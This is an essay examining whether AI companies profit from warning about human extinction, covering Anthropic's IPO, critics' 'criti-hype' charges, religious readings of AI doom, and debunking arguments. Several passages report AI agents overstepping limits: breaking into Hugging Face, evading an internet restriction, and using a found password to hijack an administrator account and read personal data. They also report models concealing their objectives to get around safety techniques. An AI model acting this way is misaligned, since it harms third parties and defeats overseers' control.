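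Surveys of AI researchers give little sign that the fear of extinction spread through the wider profession, at least until 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at major AI conferences how likely advanced AI is to have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Public statements had become far more common by then. This suggests that worried researchers became more willing to speak, or moved into more prominent positions, while the typical researcher's opinion hardly changed. But the median can stay the same even if many researchers above or below it change their estimates, and the last of these surveys was done before the AI agents of 2026.

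The most plausible history combines persuasion and selection. Between about 2000 and 2015, a small number of founders and donors came to accept the arguments that AI could cause extinction. They built organisations that attracted and selected people who were already inclined to agree. After 2022, some prominent outsiders became convinced because models had grown more capable. Selection therefore explains fairly well why fear is concentrated at Anthropic and in Berkeley, but not why Hinton left Google.

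Better data could separate these effects. Researchers could ask several thousand new computer science students for their p(doom) in their first week, before they meet any campus group, and repeat the question every year. If those who later join AI companies were already more worried at 18, selection is part of the explanation. If their estimates rise more after they join than those of similar students who went elsewhere, something about the job is making them more worried.

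The fellowships allow a cleaner test, because many have far more qualified applicants than places and organisers could choose by lottery among those they find equally good. The winners and losers would start with the same average level of worry, so any later difference would show the effect of the fellowship. The lottery wouldn't show whether that effect came from good arguments or from a wish to agree with new friends. To learn more about that, organisers could randomly assign some fellows to spend their first month with well-informed sceptics.

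It would also help to follow the people who leave. Coxon's resignation made news around the world, but someone who gradually stops believing in the danger and takes a job in another industry will probably not announce it publicly. If many people have left this way, the community looks more unanimous than it would if everyone who joined were counted.

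## Do AI companies gain by warning about their own products?

Many of the people who brought fears of human extinction to AI companies seem to have been sincere, but sincere fears can still be good for business. Critics argue that the industry's warnings help sell its products, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful enough to deserve enormous investment.

### How a warning could sell a product

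According to this argument, when a researcher at an AI company says that a future model might escape control and kill everyone, investors and customers conclude that the company is building something extraordinarily capable. They can ignore the danger because it is uncertain and would affect everyone, but they want the capability now. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, remarks in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a system able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails.

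The warning also gives the company an answer when people ask why it doesn't stop developing AI. It can repeat the argument that led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, that a careful company should build superintelligence first, and ask for more money to do so. Richard Seymour writes that "the risk is the justification" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

Warnings about AI can benefit the companies that make it without anyone planning it. Suppose investors meet ten founders, five who speak with awe and dread about superintelligence and five who describe a useful office tool. If the investors prefer the first five, those companies will grow faster, and frightened people will end up running most of the industry, though all of them may be sincere. The argument that investors favor fearful founders is much harder to refute than the claim that executives invented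 the danger.

The argument that these warnings help sales has a weakness, because danger and usefulness are different things. A model that breaks into another company's computers is capable, but it is a faulty product if it ignores its owner's limits. Customers presumably want a capable model that obeys those limits. The claim that AI will become extremely capable should therefore help sales, but the claim that nobody can control it should hurt them, unless the audience hears only the claim about capability.

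According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" and presented their company as a way to obtain the benefits and avoid the dangers. A reader could take that as an honest statement of purpose or as a very good sales pitch.

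### Criti-hype and three critics

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics more than companies. A critic who warns that social-media companies can control people's minds has accepted what those companies tell advertisers and only added that it is bad. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later objected that academics who worry about technology prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of those already causing harm.

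He has since discussed AI doom in the same terms on the Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. An AI company that warns about its own product doesn't quite fit the original definition of criti-hype, since it makes the claims that a critic would borrow. The term better fits journalists and politicians who repeat the warnings. It also applies only if the technology is less powerful than the warnings imply, so a warning that is good for business isn't necessarily criti-hype.

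Seymour, Serazio and Philip Ball all made versions of the charge in 2026, but they disagree about the danger. Seymour considers it a fantasy. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers see a model regularly behave in some way, call the pattern a goal, and then treat that goal as a real cause that could give rise to other goals, such as self-preservation.

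Seymour reads the attack on Hugging Face the same way. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his view that OpenAI had connected its models to tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, so the models did what OpenAI had set them up to do. That may be a fair description of the attack, but it isn't very reassuring, because software with no desires can still cause damage that its makers neither intended nor expected.

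Ball is more interested in who gets to speak with authority. He argues in Prospect that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that these men now seem to believe it. He thinks enthusiasts and doomers have more in common than people suppose, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. He also thinks AI already does serious harm, and that malicious people could use it to do much more.

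Serazio leaves open whether AI might cause extinction. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replies that both the risks of AI and the rewards of selling shares can be real. He considers the warnings part of the sale, whether or not anyone intends them to be.

These critics' arguments don't depend on the warnings being insincere. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Defenders of the companies often respond with evidence of sincerity, which doesn't answer the critics. They could answer them by showing that the warnings fail to attract money, customers, staff or favourable coverage.

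### Did the warnings attract investors?

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is the best available test, because investors could read the company's warnings before buying. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus, which a company must publish before such a sale, mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

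The warnings didn't keep investors away. Anthropic had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, but it sold 980 million shares at $83. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although American share indexes had fallen to their lowest levels in seven months, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

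Anthropic's offer price does not show that the warnings helped. The offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights, below the $2 trillion people were discussing in early October, before the prospectus came out (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The warnings might have lowered the price, but so might the general fall in AI shares that autumn, and the early talk may have been too optimistic.

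Anthropic's revenue growth also gave investors a much more ordinary reason to buy, one that could have persuaded people who had never heard of superintelligence. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier.

Critics and defenders have both given too much weight to the length of the warnings. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But American law requires companies to disclose the risks they know of, and a company that leaves one out gives its shareholders grounds to sue. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing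 lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

The tone of the prospectus is more informative. If talk of extinction attracted investors, we would expect Anthropic to emphasise it in the document meant to sell its shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as mundane and tried to sound like a normal business. But Mills found the warnings the most extreme in the history of such filings. Both can be right, because Mills compared the prospectus with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compared it with how large he thinks the danger is.

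Investors also have a reason to ignore extinction altogether. Someone with $100 might expect it to grow to $150 in five years if she buys AI shares, or to $110 if she leaves it in the bank, but she gets nothing either way if everyone dies.

| Chance of extinction | Expected value of shares | Expected value of savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150 | $110 |
| 10% | $135 | $99 |
| 50% | $75 | $55 |

The shares are worth 36% more than the savings in every row, so her estimate of the risk shouldn't affect her choice between them, though it might persuade her to spend the money now instead. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), a commentary in Singapore's The Business Times, makes the same point without the arithmetic and calls the purchase "both perverse and sensible".

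A disaster that people survive is different. A huge cyberattack might lead to lawsuits and strict new laws, which would reduce the value of the shares but not that of the savings. If there were a 50% chance of such an attack, and it left the shares worth $30, their expected value would fall to $90 and the savings would be the better choice.

An entirely cynical executive would therefore talk about extinction and keep quiet about smaller disasters. Amodei does talk about them. He warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, and he has predicted major job losses. This is evidence against pure cynicism, though he may still gain from some of his warnings.

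The remaining evidence about investors is mostly commentary. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, published two days after Coxon resigned, Peck (2026) called the possibility of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices. But investors who don't worry about a danger are not necessarily attracted by it.

The investor Paul Kedrosky described a different motive in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He compared buying the shares to catching "the last plane out of Saigon", a final chance to make money before a computer disaster or the loss of one's job. Fear does help to sell shares to such buyers, but they fear falling behind, as some young people in Silicon Valley already do, and that fear has little to do with extinction.

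The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* gives another reason to doubt that investors accept the whole story. Anthropic's employees tend to imagine that AI will either kill everyone or create such abundance that money hardly matters, and shares would be worthless in both cases. People who pay $83 for a share must expect Anthropic to become a very profitable company in a world that still uses money. They seem to believe the warnings that AI will be powerful but discount the predictions of extinction or extreme abundance.

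Researchers could test this directly by giving professional investors a company's accounts, adding a page about extinction for a random half of the investors, and asking them all what they would pay for a share.

### Customers, recruits and reporters

Anthropic's revenue shows that the company's warnings haven't driven away most of its customers, but it can't show that they attracted any. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, which was slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several versions of Claude and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, product quality affects sales much more than Amodei's warnings do.

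Warnings about hacking could affect customers more than warnings about extinction. The Dispatches essay *AI and Its Discontents* asserts that Anthropic's concerns about its Mythos model frightened the companies that license its products. A frightened bank might buy less, or it might buy more to find the holes in its own software before a criminal does. Huang's complaint that the industry creates a problem to create demand is plausible here. It is less plausible for warnings about extinction, because no AI company can sell a customer protection from that.

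The industry's paid advertising has little in common with its warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Other commercials present AI as a way to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If dread sold subscriptions, it would be odd for companies to spend so much on airtime that promises convenience. Serazio could reply that companies need both, because the warnings make AI seem powerful and the commercials make it seem friendly.

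In at least one case, Anthropic's caution clearly put sales at risk. The company refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using them. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. The episode is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for a principle. But the principle was about how governments might use current models, so the episode is weak evidence of why the company talks about superintelligence.

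Warnings probably do more to attract recruits than customers. Few jobs offer researchers who fear superintelligence a high salary to try to make it safe, and an employer that openly shares their fear will seem attractive. The researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic fit this explanation. So does Jasmine Sun's reporting for the *New York Times*, relayed by The Algorithmic Bridge, that Anthropic employees shrugged off a share sale that would make thousands of them millionaires.

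Stories about people who joined can't show how much the warnings help recruitment, because they omit everyone the warnings put off. Hinton told Channel 4 News that one could work for the company that worries most about safety and hope it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway", which he prefers. The companies' hiring records would be more useful. If more candidates accepted job offers from Anthropic after a prominent warning, and fewer accepted offers from its quieter competitors, the warnings would have a measurable value.

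Ball complains in Prospect that reporters treat insiders with "wide-eyed credulity" and ignore critics or put them in a box for sceptics. His best example is Hinton's appearance on *Newsnight*, where the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." One interview is weak evidence of press behaviour. Hinton had also left Google three years earlier, so the BBC was not simply passing on a company's message. A fair test would compare how often reporters quote an independent sceptic in stories about extinction and in stories about AI companies' other claims.

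The attention may not be welcome either. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, but it accused his former employer of gambling with people's lives. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Any public warning from inside a company could help such plaintiffs prove that the company knew of the danger.

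### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the companies point out that the fear is older than the products. I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion by 1965, and Shane Legg called AI the century's greatest risk when DeepMind had nothing to sell. These examples disprove the crude claim that AI companies invented the danger to raise money, but they don't answer Serazio's argument, because a company can later profit from a belief it has long and honestly held.

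People with less to gain share the fear. Hinton told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He gave Anthropic credit for discussing the danger but doubted its argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first. Someone only repeating the industry's sales pitch would be unlikely to reject its main reason for continuing. Sincere outsiders can be wrong too, as Seymour would answer, but the companies' profits alone can't explain an error that outsiders share.

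Another reply is that most industries hide their dangers. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport also compares AI with another industry, but he does so to criticize AI companies' warnings, which he calls "doom trolling". He imagines Ford admitting in a glossy report that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and adding that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds this absurd and asks AI companies to stop behaving this way.

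The comparison with Ford helps the defenders more than he suggests, since Ford would never publish such a report unless it had to. But a driver worried about a truck catching fire can avoid the danger by buying a Toyota. Customers worried about extinction gain no safety by cancelling a Claude subscription, because an AI that killed everyone would kill its competitors' customers too. AI companies can therefore warn of extinction without losing nearly as many sales as Ford would, so their warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they first appear.

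Warnings can still hurt a company if they lead to hostility or regulation. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a serious incident at any AI company could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. A Pew survey cited in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) found that 16% of Americans expect AI to be good for society and 40% expect it to be bad.

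The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* reports that voters rejected data centres in the November midterms and elected Democrats whom observers expect to slow construction. Markets then fell. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including their use of water and electricity, so it would be wrong to blame all of this on talk of extinction. Some kinds of regulation also do not harm large companies, and some critics suspect AI companies of seeking regulatory capture.

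A person can also distrust the companies and believe the warnings. A week before it published Seymour's article, Jacobin ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk as real and the concentrated power of the AI industry as the obstacle to managing it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises the left for largely refusing to engage seriously with the technology. If AI is as powerful as the insiders say, critics who dismiss every warning as marketing may help the companies by weakening the case for supervising them.

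### Pauses and the race

Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of what its leaders believe than their public statements. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI paused more work in September after an agent evaded a restriction on internet access. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

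In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had also halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions are hard to explain if the warnings are only marketing. A delay gives competitors time to catch up, and an unreleased model earns nothing. If danger attracted customers, OpenAI would have had less reason to hold back a model that exceeded its authority.

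However, both companies had just had real incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that one had used a password it found to take over an administrator's account and read someone's personal information. Companies also halt products over ordinary safety faults, as a carmaker would if it discovered faulty brakes. The pauses are therefore good evidence that the companies want to control the agents they already have, but much weaker evidence that their leaders expect a superintelligence to kill everyone.

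The pauses were also short, and the companies kept selling their existing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large training run. In mid-August the Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year. At the end of September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the figure at nearly $70 billion. Even if the newer figure is too high, the pauses don't seem to have hurt sales much.

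In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This promise is much easier to keep, but it may also be sensible, since a careful company that stops alone could let a careless one take the lead. The policy is therefore weak evidence of motive, as is a researcher's decision to stay in the job.

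Anthropic's plans for the money are more awkward. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company won't slow down alone, and its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Recursive self-improvement is also what worries Hubinger. David Hsu, of the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

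On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to ensure new systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This commitment is stronger than the February policy, and the founders are free to keep it. The Tech Portal reports that the seven of them control 50.1% of the votes, so other shareholders can't overrule them. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. That is nearly twice the $69.8 billion it must pay for computing and other commitments over the next twelve months.

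A pause of several months therefore looks affordable, but one of several years might not be, because the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, and some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. The best evidence that its warnings are sincere would be a decision to hold back a finished model while a competitor was ahead, without a recent scandal to explain it. The pauses of August and September all followed incidents, so they don't meet that standard.

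### The profit in calling the danger imaginary

The companies that supply the AI boom have an obvious interest in calming fears about AI. Nearly all of Anthropic's $895 billion will go on computing and infrastructure. If slower development reduced next year's payments by 10%, suppliers would lose about $7 billion from this one customer. Nvidia would also lose if fear of AI led to tighter export limits. The New Republic reports that Huang has worked with Trump to sell fast chips to China, while Amodei warns of what an autocratic state might do with the technology.

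Investors in data centres, and in start-ups that use other companies' models, have similar reasons to hope that the public stays calm. They can promise that AI will transform every office in the country and still dismiss the risk of extinction. Because this sales pitch advertises AI's power without the danger, it is probably more persuasive to most buyers than Amodei's.

But people's financial interests don't reliably predict what they say about the risk. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Yet Google's Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Amazon declined to endorse one. Nvidia's Huang had dismissed the fear of extinction as complete nonsense, but Nvidia was among six technology companies that together bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale.

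## Do the origins of these fears show that they are mistaken?

Commercial motives can explain why an AI company repeats a warning. Some critics argue that the warning itself is an old religious story in which a machine has taken God's place. A few of them conclude that governments can worry less about it.

### A religious story about machines

The historian David Noble made the broadest version of this argument in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced Western enthusiasm for invention to medieval monks, who thought the practical arts could help people recover the perfection Adam lost in Eden. Noble found the same hope among space programme engineers and AI pioneers, some of whom wanted to free the mind from the body.

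In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared AI forecasts with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, the present world is corrupt, God will soon sweep it away, and the faithful will live in a perfect world in purified bodies. Geraci saw the same pattern in the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would soon copy their minds into machines. Both men were optimists, so his best evidence concerns people who look forward to superintelligence rather than people who fear it.

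In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to the fear of extinction, dividing apocalyptic stories into six stages and finding all of them in the talk about AI.

| Stage | Religious version | Thelot's AI version | Fit with a forecast of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed world | sin and suffering | imperfect bodies and limited minds | weak: one can fear extinction because one likes this world |
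| Prophecy | a revealed warning | a forecast of superintelligence | good, though forecasters also give arguments |
| Trials | war, famine, deception | lost jobs and disorder | partial: a sudden takeover needs no trials |
| Survival at stake | a final battle | a superintelligence with the wrong goals | good |
| Rescue | God or a messiah | researchers who solve alignment | partial: nobody promises that they will succeed |
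| Utopia | God's kingdom | abundance and digital immortality | none: everyone is dead |

The missing utopia is the most serious mismatch. In the Book of Revelation, a new heaven and a new earth follow the destruction, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect nothing to follow it, at least for humans. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, has one ending in which the utopia comes before the destruction. In this "race" ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. The other ending, in which developers slow down and keep control, is closer to Thelot's pattern.

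Religious apocalypses also separate the faithful from the rest. Thelot asks who will be "saved" by AI and suspects it will be the people who can afford it. That is a good question about copying minds into computers, but an AI that killed everyone would kill the people who worried about it along with those who didn't.

Another difference is that most AI warnings are conditional. Thelot describes the cataclysm in both kinds of story as inevitable, and as necessary for paradise. But Paul Christiano wrote that people will lose control *if* they build superintelligence without better alignment. His warning is more like Jonah's than like the Book of Revelation. Jonah warned the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city, but they changed their ways and God spared them. The difference seems to affect what believers will support. In Billet and colleagues' survey, belief in human causes went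 with more support for drastic action, and belief in divine causes with less.

The six stages are also very general. Thelot illustrates them with an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Astronomers who had found a real asteroid would tell a story with most of the same stages, because any warning about a grave danger describes a threat and a possible rescue. A story's resemblance to Revelation is therefore no guide to whether its warning is true.

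Christianity alone does not seem to produce such fears. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution, when Europeans were more devout than they are now. The closest example it finds in the later nineteenth century is intellectuals' worry that coal would run out. Religion may have supplied the images and plot, but the fears seem to have required frightening technology as well.

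### Prophecy as power

The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more interested in what prophets gain. In *Conjuring the End*, an essay from early 2025, she draws on Noble's history to argue that people who credibly claimed secret knowledge of humanity's inevitable future gained political power. She thinks technology investors are now doing the same by presenting AGI as inevitable and as a source of either salvation or doom, which raises the value of the companies building it and gives their owners more influence over policy.

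Peter Thiel is one of her main examples. His business book *Zero to One* advises founders to build a company around a secret and calls a great company "a conspiracy to change the world". In October 2024 his investment firm, Founders Fund, held an "Apocalypse Ball" and invited both "the most dedicated doomers" and people who want to develop technology as fast as possible.

Schwarz's argument fits the founders who say that someone will build AGI anyway, so it had better be them, but it fits Yudkowsky badly. He denies that superintelligence is inevitable and wants governments to stop it, which would ruin many of the investors she describes. She also counts Altman among the accelerationists, who want unrestrained AI development, although he signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

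The forecasts could be correct even where she is right about power. The virus that spread in 2020 was real, and epidemiologists gained a great deal of influence because they claimed to know what it would do.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel has his own religious account of the fear of AI, and in it he casts the people calling for restraint as the danger. In September and October 2025 he gave four off-the-record lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power over the world before it ends. *The Washington Post* reviewed recordings of the lectures.

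Thiel argues that people who constantly hear about nuclear war, climate change and AI may become afraid enough to accept a world government that promises them peace and safety. In his view, such a government would have to restrain science everywhere, and nobody could escape it if it became a tyranny. Thiel said that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples of such people were the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund.

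Thelot, by contrast, casts the superintelligence itself as the Antichrist, because it would deceive people and seize power. The same scripture can support opposite conclusions about AI, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

Thiel's argument can also be made without scripture. People might be unable to remove an authority strong enough to stop every AI project on Earth. Supporters of a global ban need an answer to that, even if they think the Antichrist is a myth and know that Thiel invests in AI. Rejecting his worry because he found it in the Bible would be as poorly reasoned as rejecting Yudkowsky's because it resembles something in the Bible.

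### What an origin can prove

Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence about the molecule, but later X-ray measurements showed that benzene does have a ring of carbon atoms.

Thelot's essay contains a clear case of the fallacy. Thelot infers from the similarities between AI forecasts and religious ones that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of old, buried fears. The similarities might explain why people find the warnings gripping, but a government can't use them to judge whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

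In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who compares the doomers' method to Harry Potter fan fiction, some of which Yudkowsky wrote. Mock also claims that nearly all their forecasts have been wrong. The fan fiction comparison doesn't show that their fears are mistaken, but a record of failed forecasts would count against their methods, wherever they learned them.

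*Palladium* gives a longer record of failed predictions. Before AI, people expected nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, or global warming to destroy civilisation, and so far none of them has. This record is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who is certain of doom, but a weaker reason to dismiss a moderate risk. If each of these four dangers had an independent 10% chance of destroying civilisation, there would still be about a 66% chance that none of them did (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The record also could never include a correct forecast of human extinction, since nobody would be left to write it down. *Palladium* accepts that each forecast has its own reasoning, which needs to be judged separately.

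Believing a forecast can also change whether it comes true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The belief that a rival is about to build superintelligence may similarly have started a race. A warning can also prevent the disaster it describes if people take precautions, and it will then look like a false alarm.

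In his main argument, Jedlička criticises a doom narrative without discussing the people who tell it. He objects that scenarios in which humans gradually lose control of the economy, culture and politics to AI show society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people form movements, pass laws and refuse to use things. His objection would be just as good if the scenarios had come from people with no ties to Silicon Valley.

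### How much is an insider's warning worth?

A more careful critic can use origins without committing the fallacy, by making a debunking argument: if someone would hold a belief whether or not it were true, the fact that they believe it is no evidence that it is true. This doesn't show that the belief is false. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 39°C shows a fever in everybody, so its reading is no evidence of whether a particular patient has one.

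The strength of a warning depends on how often insiders would give it if the danger were real, compared with how often they would if it were not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the danger is real in 100 and not in the other 900. In every row, insiders warn 90% of the time when the danger is real.

| How often insiders warn when there is no danger | Worlds with a warning and a real danger | Worlds with a warning and no danger | Chance of danger after a warning |
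|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 60% | 90 | 540 | about 14% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

If insiders rarely raise false alarms, their warning raises the chance from 10% to 50% (90 ÷ 180). If they warn 60% of the time even when nothing is wrong, it rises only to about 14% (90 ÷ 630). In the last row, the debunking succeeds completely, because insiders warn equally often whether or not something is wrong. The chance then stays at 10% rather than falling to zero, because the debunking doesn't remove whatever reasons there were for the original 10%.

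A critic who wanted to put the chance of danger below 10% would have to show that insiders warn more often when there is no danger. That could happen if companies with dangerous products kept quiet while companies with harmless ones boasted about how powerful theirs were. If insiders warned 30% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, a warning would lower the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 5%.

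Much of what critics say about AI companies is about false alarms. Newport thinks that rationalists have always talked about AI this way. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, suggests that Coxon was "huffing the fumes" at work. If they are right, insiders would give many warnings even in a safe world, and the 60% row may be closer to the truth than the 10% row. But neither explanation can show that the claim is "absolutely preposterous", as Hamiel calls it, because showing that requires arguments about AI.

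Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that whistleblowers can benefit personally, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, but concludes that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

Ten warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. With the 60% rate of false alarms, a second, fully independent warning would raise the chance from 14% to 20%. If the second person is only repeating the first, it stays at 14%. So agreement among friends in Berkeley should count for much less than the same number of warnings from people like Hinton and Bengio, who reached their views outside that community.

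People can also agree about all this and still disagree about the danger. Someone who initially puts the risk at 0.1% instead of 10% will end up at only about 0.9%, even if insiders rarely raise false alarms. The initial estimate has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the arguments about superintelligence, which readers can examine without trusting the people who make them. In Prospect, Philip Ball complained that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. His complaint was fair, since most of the audience was relying on the two men's authority. Knowing the origins of the claims would have helped that audience judge how much to trust the men, but not whether Good's 1965 argument is sound.

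### Pinker and Alexander

People who dismiss the danger should face the same test. Someone who sells AI chips has a reason to call the danger nonsense whether or not it exists. Suppose he would call it nonsense 90% of the time if there were no danger and 80% of the time if there were. A listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should then lower it only to about 9% after hearing him.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, does not sell chips, but he has a reputation to protect because he expressed scepticism about AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his best-selling defence of the idea of progress. He has also explained the fear partly by its origins. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective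 altruist communities.

Membership in a group that holds a belief proves little about whether the belief is true. Adding one doubtful assumption after another, however, is a flaw in reasoning. If an argument depends on five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the conclusion is only about 33% likely. This is a fair criticism, but it applies to one route to disaster at a time, and several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk.

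On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, saying that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" for long enough. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs rather than truth. Alexander had also accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Both claims would be arguments from origin. Pinker denied making personal attacks and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, but he called most doom scenarios preposterous.

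The rest of the exchange was better because it was mostly about AI. Pinker argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, he also argued that people who predict doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admitted that he had underestimated language models. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

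Alexander replied that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a given test. He also mentioned a joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake may be longer than a person but not taller, yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than both.

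Alexander then listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker had doubted that AI would improve much. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that during the 2022 argument he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and Pinker by its blunders.

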